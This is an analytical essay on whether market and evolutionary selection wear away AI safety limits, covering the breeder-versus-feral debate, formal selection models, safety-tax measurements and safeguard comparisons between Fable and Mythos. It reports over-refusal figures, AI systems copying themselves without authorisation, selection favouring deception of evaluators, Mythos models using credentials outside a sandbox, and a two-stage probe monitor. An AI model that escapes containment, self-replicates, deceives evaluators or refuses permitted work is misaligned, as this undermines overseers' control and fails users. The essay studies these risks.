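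Breeding is already common. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder varies the instructions given to language models and keeps the better versions. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations until some of the central ideas of machine learning re-emerged.

The best-known software ecosystem is Tierra, which Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. Small programs in Tierra copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and Ray set no goal for them. Some became parasites, which saved resources by leaving out the copying instructions and using those of their neighbours. Hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. Cooperative programs also evolved, and cheats invaded them. This is good evidence that selfish behaviour can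 emerge in software with almost no intelligence. But copying was the only way to succeed in Tierra, so it is not evidence about a market where somebody has to buy the product.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry believe that AI is gradually moving towards the ecosystem scenario. But according to The Brighter Side of News, they said that self-improving systems mostly remained in sandboxes under human oversight, that known agents could not fully replicate themselves, and that the breeder scenario was less likely to end in catastrophe. Their remedies include requiring human approval before a system may deploy or host itself, and recording where modified models came from. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which announced the paper, reported a stronger demand, that people keep "absolute and complete" centralised control over AI reproduction.

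In July, PNAS published Boudry's commentary *Domesticated, not feral*. It condenses a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, in which Boudry goes through the April paper's objections to the domestication analogy.

One objection to comparing AI development with farm breeding is that farmers select for traits such as milk yield or the size of a corn stalk, which don't help a cow or a plant to escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people stay in control because they have more of it. Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and the machines now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves in a game, whereas an agent may have a bank account and permission to run code. Boudry's answer shows that ability doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape,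 but not that an able agent with more ways to act would be as easy to stop as a chess program.

A second objection concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download and alter. The April paper compares this situation to ecology more than to husbandry, because so many users, hobbyists and competitors choose among the variants. Boudry points out that domestication has usually been like this. Thousands of people produced the medieval dog breeds and crop varieties without a central programme, and often without any plan. Because their aims differed, the breeds developed in many directions. A diversity of selectors should also make it less likely that AI systems all become selfish.

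This works as long as the selectors want different things. A bank and a film studio will want different agents, but both may prefer agents that finish sooner and cost less. If a limit slows agents down in nearly every job, thousands of independent buyers could select against it.

The April paper also warned that selection continues after a system leaves its developer. A company might select for docility, but a social media platform might then select for variants that hold people's attention, or a criminal for those that evade filters. Boudry concedes that this may happen but says that people would still be doing the breeding. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible, and the harm came from the pursuit of profit, not from blind evolution. Boudry thus preserves the distinction between blind and directed selection, but he concedes much of the argument about restraint,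 because people who select deliberately may still choose systems with fewer limits.

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see this open-ended process as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry notes that people chose the tests, a set of software bugs to fix and a collection of coding challenges, and that an agent's score largely determined whether new versions were made from it. This counts as breeding under the definitions both sides use. An agent that improves its own ability to write code could become better at escaping human control over selection, but the selection doesn't reward it for doing so.

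Boudry also agrees with the April paper that imperfect containment would strengthen feral systems, because only the variants that evade control would survive to multiply. Heavy use of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria in the same way. In Quillette, he notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort. He thinks it plausible that somebody will eventually release self-replicating AI, by accident or on purpose. He expects a long arms race to follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no final victory for either side.

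Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour. A dog breeder can see whether a dog has bitten anyone so far. If an AI system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, ten thousand tests will most likely miss the failure, and the developer will copy the system along with harmless ones. They added that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse.

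Müller and colleagues also cited experiments in which AI systems had replicated themselves without being told to and had made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced this ability, but they consider it important because it could let evolution begin outside human control. To form a feral population, the copies would also have to keep finding computers to run on, differ from one another, and pass those differences on for many generations.

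In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry granted that breeders of AI will see only outward behaviour and that this carries some risk. But he pointed out that all breeders worked this way until genetic engineering, and they still produced tame animals. Both points are sound, but they apply to different traits. Selection on behaviour works well for traits that show up often, such as how an agent talks to customers, but poorly for limits that matter only in rare emergencies, because until an emergency arrives, a system that has lost such a limit looks the same as one that has kept it.

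Boudry and the April paper also disagreed about what to do while uncertain. The paper appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection against irreversible harm. Boudry objected that people applying the principle have often ignored the harm of doing without a technology, such as nuclear power or genetically modified crops. He nonetheless supports the paper's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

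If everybody opposes feral AI, regulators need some way of telling when a system is approaching that condition. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed an assessment of five properties:

- whether a system can create new instances of itself;
- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist in later versions;
- whether it has ways of varying them, such as rewriting its own code;
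- what selection pressures act on it, including tests, sales and the avoidance of shutdown;
- what it can reach, for example web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

They would set definite rules for release based on the results. A system could not rent cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and it would have to pass shutdown tests set in advance. Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep records of each lineage's instructions, memory and modifications.

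The assessment would help detect a loop that can run without people. It would be less useful for detecting a gradual loss of restraint in an ordinary market, because a firm can loosen its own limits without letting anything replicate by itself. Rana and Singh's lineage records would help there too, since they could show whether limits survive from one version to the next, which is the part of the first premise that has the least evidence.

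### When AI systems design their successors

Boudry and Friederich don't think selection would become blind if AI systems, rather than people, did most of the design work, because an intelligent system could plan its own evolution at least as deliberately as human breeders do. A system far more intelligent than people would have little reason to leave its future to trial and error. But its ability to plan doesn't guarantee that its goals would match people's, and there are two mathematical models of what could happen next.

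In Harris (2026), *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, AI systems design their descendants while people decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. That allocation is the system's fitness. Let **y**(*t*) list how much there is of each possible program in generation *t*. Then

$$\mathbf{y}(t+1) = \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{y}(t)$$

The matrix **F** multiplies each program by its fitness, and people control it. The matrix **Q** contains the probability that one program will design another, which people don't control because it depends on what the programs do when they run. In biology, the equivalent of **Q** describes small, random mutations that later mutations can undo. Harris replaces these with an infinite branching tree, in which a program's successor may have little in common with it and no lineage ever returns to an earlier design.

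Without mutation, average fitness can't fall, because in each generation it rises by the variance in fitness divided by the average. If two equally common systems grow by factors of 1.1 and 1.3, the average growth factor rises from 1.2 to about 1.208 in one generation as the faster system gains share. But if both systems then design worse successors, the average may fall. Harris gives the extreme case of a program that designs exactly one successor, which designs exactly one more, and so on. Fitness declines towards zero in this case, and selection can't prevent it because there is never an alternative to select.

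Long-run success in the model therefore depends on a "lineage exponent", which measures how fast a program's whole line of descendants grows. For example, one program might triple in the first generation but have descendants that only replace themselves, while a rival only replaces itself at first but has descendants that double every generation. After three generations, the first line has grown threefold and the second fourfold, and the gap keeps widening. A restrained system could likewise win despite being slower at its own work if it were better at designing successors.

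Harris then adds the assumptions that fitness has an upper bound and that every AI has some fixed minimum chance, η, of producing a "locked" line of descendants just like itself. Under these assumptions, the population's fitness converges on the highest value that any reachable program can attain. A good design no longer disappears when its other descendants are redesigned, because the locked descendants preserve it and outgrow the rest.

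The locking assumption requires a strong form of inheritance, and it might not hold for restraint. A system that designs its successor could leave out a limit even without selection against that limit. In the Price equation, average restraint would then fall through changes within lineages, without restrained lineages becoming less common. It could rise in the same way if systems gave their successors stricter limits.

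A further result, from Harris, bears on Boudry and Friederich's doubts about deception. Harris shows that if fitness is the sum of a system's real capability and its ability to deceive the people who judge it, evolution will select for both. These people have foresight and don't want to be deceived, but they can't tell whether a high score comes from capability or deception. Directed selection can therefore increase deception if deception raises scores and the evaluators don't catch it. Boudry would answer that AI companies do catch such behaviour and retrain their models against it. If so, deception lowers fitness and the result no longer applies.

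Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. That would leave less room for deceiving evaluators, but it could work against other kinds of restraint. If the criterion is how much an advertising campaign sells, an agent that breaks privacy law to sell more would score higher without any deception, unless the criterion also counted the violation. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AI systems and doesn't let them adjust their design strategies in response to each other or to people, so it doesn't account for the borrowing that Boudry and Friederich emphasise.

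*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three mechanisms by how quickly they let a population adapt when its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, individuals inherit fixed behaviour, and the better-adapted ones become more common. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, individuals decide how many variants of themselves to try, generate and evaluate them, and keep the best for further learning.

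The model is deliberately simple. Each member of a large lineage chooses one of two actions, and in each generation the environment rewards only one of them. The first action succeeds with probability *p*, and members who choose the other one then have no offspring. A lineage in which everybody always chose the same action would eventually die out, so the fastest-growing lineage is one in which a fraction *p* of members choose the first action. If the fraction is *f* instead, the growth lost per generation, which Lo and Zhao call growth regret, is

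$$p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

If *p* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.5, the loss is about 0.19, so a perfectly adapted lineage outgrows this one by about 21 per cent a generation. If the adapted lineage starts at one-millionth of the other's size, it needs about 72 generations on average to match it, or about 108 if it starts at one-billionth. Darwinian adaptation can therefore take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour is rare at first.

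Learning removes this dependence, because individuals can move towards the best behaviour without waiting for a rare lineage to take over. Lo and Zhao prove that, when learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest in the long run, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian evolution. Trying more variants always speeds up adaptation. For the easiest problems, the gain grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from ten to a hundred helps about as much as going from one to ten. For harder problems, the gain levels off.

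They give a recent example of large-scale search that resembles this process. In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked in parallel on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, sharing partial results and building on the promising ones. People had chosen the problem, but the agents went through many rounds of variation and selection and found a solution in about 88 hours.

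Given these results, the speed of change depends less on competition between developers. If fewer limits bring higher returns, agents that learn could find the profitable behaviour themselves and pass it on, without rivals having to displace restrained systems over many generations. Limits that agents can't alter, such as a cap enforced on the developer's hardware, would slow this down. The model can't be used to predict dates, because its generations have no fixed length and its environment offers only two actions.

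Lo and Zhao also consider what happens when the agents' evaluator has the wrong target. The agents improve quickly by the evaluator's measure, but their true growth regret never disappears, and trying more variants only takes them to the wrong behaviour sooner. If the best value of *f* is 0.8 but the evaluator rewards 0.6, a lineage that adapts perfectly to the evaluator still grows about 9 per cent more slowly each generation than it could. Natural selection on real results can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly, and only for mistakes that reduce growth. It would not correct rule-breaking that harms strangers without harming the agent's owner.

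### What the first premise needs

The disagreement over whether selection is blind matters a great deal for Hendrycks's prediction that AI systems will become selfish, but less for whether unrestrained systems will outcompete restrained ones. The Price equation has no term for who or what does the selecting, so a population changes in the same way whether the losing variants died in a drought or were rejected by buyers. Buyers who choose with complete foresight can move the market in either direction. A company might compare two agents and buy one because it ignores copyright, while a hospital might refuse any agent that can't be switched off.

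The premise needs limits to carry over from one version to the next, at least in developers' policies. Where they do, directed selection is enough to make restrained systems rarer or more common, depending on how much a limit disadvantages a system and what the selectors reward.

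## What restraint costs and how fast the cost adds up

The argument's second premise is that restraint slows an AI system's spread. A limit can make the system worse at its work, make it more expensive to run, or delay its release. To some extent, developers can choose which of these drawbacks to accept. When the US company Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it accepted a slightly less useful product in exchange for an earlier release. To release the model both safely and quickly, it tuned the safeguards to block doubtful requests. It expected them to catch some harmless requests and to trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

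### The safety tax

Researchers use the terms "alignment tax" and "safety tax" for the performance a model loses to safety measures. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to image classifiers, which became less accurate when engineers trained them to resist deliberately misleading images. Lin and colleagues later found that training language models on human feedback made them worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Huang and colleagues then trained a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, on two safety datasets and found that it lost more of its general ability the safer it became.

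The survey went as far as defining the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. Later work leaves that open. *SAVeR²* (2026) compares a model's reasoning score before safety training, *J*(θ₀), with its score afterwards, *J*(θ). The tax is then

$$\max\{0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\}$$

so a model that reasons at least as well after safety training has paid nothing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, concludes that the evidence calls for measuring safety and usefulness together and doesn't support assuming an unavoidable loss.

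The size of the loss depends heavily on the model and the task. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested two small open models with an added component that lets the user adjust the strength of alignment. The table gives their percentage scores at settings 0 and 2.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, at 0 | Llama 3.1 8B, at 2 | Qwen2.5 7B, at 0 | Qwen2.5 7B, at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.8 | 60.0 | 71.4 | 69.3 |
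| General knowledge in Chinese (CMMLU) | 47.6 | 48.0 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.0 | 54.7 | 82.2 | 65.5 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 54.3 | 61.1 | 56.4 | 61.1 |

The paper describes the decline in reasoning as slight. That is fair for Llama, but Qwen lost a fifth of its mathematics score. Both models scored higher on the truthfulness test after alignment. The alignment also covered helpfulness and honesty, so the figures don't isolate the effect of limits.

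How much reasoning ability a model loses also depends on the training method. Huang and colleagues had let safety training change every parameter in the model. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared that approach with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 adjustable values instead of about 16.8 million. The researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests using each method, had another model judge the safety of the answers, and tested reasoning in mathematics, science and coding. They concluded that LoRA avoids the loss in reasoning ability. If so, at least part of the loss Huang and colleagues measured came from their training method, and developers can avoid that part while still teaching models to refuse.

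Other researchers have tried to protect reasoning more directly. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites evidence that safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning damage the model's reasoning less.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) intervenes at an earlier stage by adding synthetic text to the data from which a model first learns, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it has a low tax, which includes both lost capability and the difficulty of implementing it. That would bias any survey of AI products, because the restraints we can observe in them are mostly those with a low tax. Developers may have rejected restraints with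 a high tax before anyone could measure it.

Refusing to answer can also make a model less useful. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested language models on sensitive and benign questions about 16 countries. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9 per cent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 per cent of the benign ones. In some cases a model refused even though its internal probabilities matched the data from people, which means it could have answered.

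Across 17 models of known size, the correlation between size and this difference was 0.17, which could easily be chance. The stage of training had a clearer effect. In two model families, the difference grew when developers moved from training models to imitate example answers to training them on preferences, and it grew again with reinforcement learning. Excess refusals therefore seem to depend on choices that a developer could revise. In the meantime, someone who needs an answer about a sensitive subject has a reason to switch to a less restrained model.

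### One model with two sets of limits

Most of these experiments used small models that few companies would pay for. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models allow a comparison among leading commercial models. Each Fable model has a Mythos counterpart with identical weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Fable is generally available and has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Because the weights are identical, differences between their scores should come from the safeguards. The comparison can't show whether safety training lowers performance, because both versions had the same training.

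Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes the model's cybersecurity safeguards. A small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then checks the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether a request is blocked. On most of Anthropic's products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

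Anthropic ran both versions on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 practical tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proof. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent over 660 trials and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent over 990. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap of 5.1 points is about two standard errors of the difference, if the errors are independent. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic attributing the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened", and points out that none of the task categories involves cybersecurity. Customers were losing about 8 per cent of the score on work that the safeguards were not meant to affect.

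The gap was much smaller in November, when Anthropic released version 5.2. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable and 75.3 per cent for Mythos. The standard error on that benchmark was 3.5 to 4.5 points in September, so the 0.7-point difference is indistinguishable from zero.

Because the two benchmarks differ, the smaller gap doesn't prove that the safeguards now interfere less. The number of blocks is better evidence. Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and the company says the new safeguards are just as robust. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) had already reported, two months after launch,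 that biology-related switches to a weaker model had fallen by about 85 per cent. In this case, most of the interference came from imprecise safeguards, and engineers removed much of it within months.

The measured rate of safeguard interventions depends on whether one counts sessions, tasks, runs or turns. Anthropic put the figure for Fable 5 at under 5 per cent of sessions, but the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the older fallback model was used on about 8 per cent of its tasks. When Anthropic had teams of Fable 5.1 agents reconstruct computer programs, the fallback model took at least one turn in 72 per cent of runs, but less than 1 per cent of all turns. Long tasks give a safeguard many chances to trigger, so restraint could become a greater disadvantage as customers hand over longer jobs, unless each interruption is brief.

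In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5.1's safeguards triggered so consistently that it performed almost exactly like the older Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1, with the safeguards off, wrote working exploits for known Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 trials. A firm that tests its clients' defences by attacking them would have a strong reason to buy from a less restrained rival, while a firm of architects might never notice the safeguards. A limit's average effect is therefore a poor guide to how it affects a developer in a particular niche.

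The restrained version, Fable 5.2, still came first on Artificial Analysis's index of overall capability, with 65 points, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. This is good evidence that a developer can keep strict limits on some uses and stay in the lead. It is weaker evidence that the limits have no competitive effect, because a developer with a better underlying model could lose part of its lead to them and still rank first. Gemini also has safeguards, so the ranking doesn't compare a restrained system with an unrestrained one.

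Some earlier results were less favourable to Anthropic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests that triggered Fable 5's safeguards. In one, the model's overall pass rate was 22 per cent, against 24 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When the leading models are this close, a small handicap can change their ranking.

How much a developer loses by restraining its model also depends on what would have happened without the safeguards. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the public was never going to get Mythos, so the realistic alternative to Fable was the weaker Opus. On that view, a safeguard that sends 5 per cent of requests to Opus still leaves customers better off, since they would otherwise have had Opus for all of them. Anthropic likewise says the safeguards allow it to offer the model to everyone. But this reasoning holds only for a developer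 that would refuse to sell the model without safeguards. A less scrupulous rival could offer the same capability to anybody, and Fable would then be competing with something like Mythos.

A safeguard can make a product less safe as well as less capable. paddo reports that in one set of simulated attacks on Fable 5.1, the safeguards passed 64 per cent of requests to an older, less capable model. Every successful attack came through those requests, and none came from the 2,826 answers that Fable gave itself.

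More encouragingly, Anthropic's Mythos model became more restrained and more capable between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic tested Mythos in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment that a model is supposed to stay within. Most of the tasks were impossible to complete without escaping, so a restrained model would fail them. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. From 5.1 to 5.2, the share of published software flaws that Mythos could rediscover rose from 78.3 to 89.6 per cent, though a less restrained version 5.2 might have done better still. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so it may be less restrained in ordinary use.

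### Money and delay

A safeguard needs computing power to run, and the two-stage design reduces the amount needed. Suppose the probe adds 0.1 per cent to the computing power used for each request, and the second model adds 10 per cent for each request it examines. If the probe flags one request in twenty, the average increase is 0.6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the second model examined every request.

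Anthropic's prices show no charge for the safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) sets the same price for both versions, at $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the customer sends and $40 per million the model writes, a fifth less than for version 5.1. The safeguards may still burden customers indirectly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, requests that Fable 5 passed to the older model still counted towards the bill. By default, customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, which some companies' own rules may forbid.

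Delay is potentially a much greater disadvantage. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic first judged the original Mythos too disruptive for any existing safeguards and gave it to only a handful of organisations. Anthropic released a public version less than three months later.

Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In those ten weeks, Fable's score on Terminal-Bench-Science rose 22 points, from 52.6 to 74.6 per cent. The safeguards lowered the newer model's score by about a point at most, and possibly not at all. A developer choosing between releasing with imperfect safeguards and waiting ten weeks for better ones would usually lose far more by waiting.

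Whether a delay keeps adding up depends on whether engineers can start the next model during it. Suppose two developers each take six months to build a model, and one of them holds each finished model back for two months of tests. If its engineers start the next model during the tests, its releases stay two months behind its rival's. If they have to wait until the tests are over, each cycle takes eight months. After four years the cautious developer has released six models and its rival eight, and the gap keeps growing.

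### A limit on chips

US export controls restrict the advanced AI chips that Chinese developers can buy. This puts a limit on their computing power that they didn't choose and that their US competitors don't face.

In July 2026, Artificial Analysis gave 57 points on its index to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 61, Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Kimi K3 was thus about 7 per cent below the leader. It scored a point more than Opus 4.8, the model that Fable 5 had displaced about five weeks before Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3. (These scores aren't comparable with Fable 5.2's 65 points in November, since Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index. Fable 5 itself had scored 64.9 in June.)

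Kimi K3 was also cheaper, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25 for Opus 5 (Buntz, 2026, *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks*). A buyer who cared about cost might well have chosen Kimi K3, even though its developer had fewer chips.

The index may understate how much the chip limit holds Chinese developers back. On 22 July the White House accused a Chinese lab of covertly distilling Fable 5, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute doubted that distillation alone could explain such a strong model, because Fable had been back on the market only since 1 July. If Chinese developers do learn from American models, they get some of the benefit of chips they don't have. Learning from a leader's models in this way makes a limit less of a handicap for a follower than it would be for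 the leader.

An index of capability also doesn't measure how many customers a developer can serve. A company short of chips may build an excellent model but be unable to run enough copies of it. Moonshot partly avoided this problem by publishing Kimi K3's weights, which lets others run the model on their own hardware. The model can then spread faster than Moonshot's own chip supply would allow, but Moonshot may receive less of the revenue.

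### How long a takeover takes

Even a small handicap compounds if it lasts. Call one round of releases and purchases a cycle, and suppose unrestrained systems grow by a factor of 1 + *s* relative to restrained ones in each cycle. If *p* is the unrestrained share of the market, the ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) is multiplied by 1 + *s* every time. At a share of 10 per cent the ratio is 1/9, and at 90 per cent it is 9, so it has to rise 81-fold. The number of cycles this takes is

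$$n = \frac{\ln 81}{\ln(1+s)}$$

With an advantage of 20 per cent per cycle, *n* is about 24, and with an advantage of 2 per cent, it is about 222. If a cycle lasts six months, the takeover takes 12 years in the faster case and 111 years in the slower one. The outcome is the same, but a 12-year decline is a commercial problem for today's developers, while a 111-year decline leaves plenty of time for laws, technology and developers to change.

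None of the measurements above is a value of *s*, because a benchmark score isn't a growth rate. As a rough illustration, if sales grew in proportion to scores, the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 would give an *s* of about 0.09 and a takeover in 50 cycles, or 25 years. The gap between the 5.2 versions would give a takeover in about 470 cycles. Buyers may respond to scores much more sharply than this. If every customer bought whichever model scored highest, a half-point difference could decide the whole market in one round of contracts. Buyers may also barely respond to scores if other features matter more to them.

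The formula also assumes *s* stays the same. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks with a version that blocked less than half as often, so the handicap measured in September lasted less than one six-month cycle. A steady decline over decades requires a handicap that engineers repeatedly fail to remove, or new handicaps that keep replacing old ones.

Hendrycks would expect a much faster process because he argues that evolution depends on the number of generations, not on absolute time. AI systems that modified themselves could go through many generations in minutes. With one cycle a day, an advantage of 20 per cent per cycle would produce a takeover in less than a month. But shorter cycles speed up the takeover only if the advantage per cycle stays as large. When customers do the selecting, the pace depends on how quickly they compare products and change suppliers. An unrestrained system's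 advantage of 20 per cent over six months is only about 0.1 per cent a day, so dividing it into daily cycles would still give a takeover in 12 years. Hendrycks's argument applies better to systems that can spread without a buyer.

### Being outgrown and loosening

The takeover formula keeps every developer's policy fixed. The Price equation adds the developers that change theirs. To apply it to the share of restrained developers, let *z* be 1 for a restrained developer and 0 for an unrestrained one, so that the average of *z* is the restrained share. Suppose that share is 90 per cent, and that restrained developers grow 1.5-fold in a cycle while the rest grow 1.6-fold. The average growth factor is

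$$\bar w = 0.9 \times 1.5 + 0.1 \times 1.6 = 1.51$$

In the selection term, the covariance between growth and restraint is the average of *wz* minus the product of the two separate averages:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} = \frac{1.35 - 1.51 \times 0.9}{1.51} \approx -0.006$$

So selection lowers the restrained share by about 0.6 percentage points in the cycle. The effect is small partly because there are so few unrestrained developers to take customers away. If every developer were restrained, the covariance term would be zero because developers would not vary in restraint.

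Now suppose that 5 per cent of the restrained developers also loosen their limits during the cycle. For them *z* changes from 1 to 0, and for everybody else it doesn't change. The other term weights these changes by growth, because a developer that has grown takes more of the market with it when it changes policy:

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w} = \frac{0.9 \times 1.5 \times (-0.05)}{1.51} \approx -0.045$$

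The restrained share falls from 90 to about 85 per cent. Loosening accounts for about 4.5 points of this, more than seven times as much as selection, and almost all of the fall comes from developers that are still in business and growing.

If these rates continued, the restrained share would drop from 90 to 10 per cent in about 25 cycles. Selection alone would take 68 cycles and loosening alone 43. Loosening has the larger effect while most developers are still restrained, because many of them could still change their minds. Selection has the larger effect once the restrained share falls below a quarter.

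The 5 per cent is an assumption, but even a little loosening can outweigh a modest difference in growth. In this example, loosening initially has as much effect as selection if only about one in 150 restrained developers loosens per cycle. Someone who watched only for restrained companies losing customers could therefore miss most of the decline.

Unrestrained developers can also adopt limits. If about one in 18 of them did so each cycle and no restrained developer loosened its limits, these switches would offset the initial effect of selection, and the restrained share would stay at 90 per cent.

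The second part of the equation, which Harris calls the mutation term, includes unintended changes as well as deliberate ones. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites work by Li and colleagues, who found that training a reasoning model on worked chains of thought can severely damage its safety. If a developer improves a model's reasoning this way and doesn't repair the damage, the new version is less restrained than the old one, even though nobody chose to relax a limit and no customers switched to a competitor.

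### The break-even point

Suppose a limit reduces a developer's growth factor by a fraction *k*, and customers or others who value the limit then raise that factor by a fraction *r*. The developer keeps up with its unrestrained rivals if (1 − *k*)(1 + *r*) is at least 1, which means

$$r \ge \frac{k}{1-k}$$

If a limit reduces the growth factor by 10 per cent, the benefits of restraint have to raise it by about 11 per cent to make up the loss. The percentage increase has to be larger than the reduction because it applies to a factor that is already smaller. The difference is tiny for small reductions, since a 2 per cent reduction needs an increase of about 2.04 per cent, but it grows as reductions get larger. If a limit halves the growth factor, the benefits have to double it.

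In the example with growth factors of 1.5 and 1.6, the limit lowers the growth factor by 6.25 per cent, and the break-even reward is about 6.7 per cent. If customers, insurers or governments supplied that reward, selection against restraint would stop. Developers might still loosen their limits, because at break-even they would grow equally fast with or without them and so would have no commercial reason to keep them.

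## What customers, users and governments reward

The argument's third premise is that if a limit slows an AI system's spread, the people and organizations that influence which systems get used won't favor it enough to make up the loss. They include companies that buy agents, people who chat with them, armies, investors and regulators, and they don't all want the same thing.

### Less safety or more capability

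Hendrycks believes competition has been eroding the safety of AI for decades. The switch from Deep Blue's inspectable rules to AlphaZero's self-taught play is part of a longer trend of programmers specifying less. At first they wrote a system's rules themselves. Later they specified only the features it should look for, then let it find the features on its own, and finally stopped supervising that learning too. Researchers who used to talk about "designing" AI systems now talk about "steering" them. Hendrycks grants that companies have some economic incentive to make models safer, but thinks the desire for performance outweighs it.

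This history shows that some safety properties became rarer, but not that anybody selected against them. People who breed white cats with blue eyes get many deaf kittens, because the traits often go together, but they would gladly take a kitten that could hear. Developers may have accepted opacity in the same way, because it came with deep learning. In Hendrycks's examples the opaque system is also the stronger one, so to show that buyers select against transparency itself, he would need a case in which two systems performed equally well and buyers chose the opaque one.

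If buyers don't care about a limit that lowers performance, selection for capability alone can still remove it. But chess is a poor test of whether buyers care, because a chess program that nobody understands can't hurt anyone.

ChatGPT is a better test than Deep Blue. Hendrycks notes that within days of its release, users had gotten it to explain how to build a bomb and hotwire a car. But its developers had tried to make it refuse such requests, a restraint Deep Blue never needed. As AI became a product for the general public, developers lost some safety properties but added some limits.

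### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks by citing two dangerous technologies that became safer under competition, one of which is air travel. Airlines publish their safety records, investigate accidents thoroughly and try to convince passengers that they take safety seriously. Those that cut corners can lose a lot of money. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

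Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents and waste, although early critics predicted that suppliers racing to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. Some analysts now think the safety rules are excessive.

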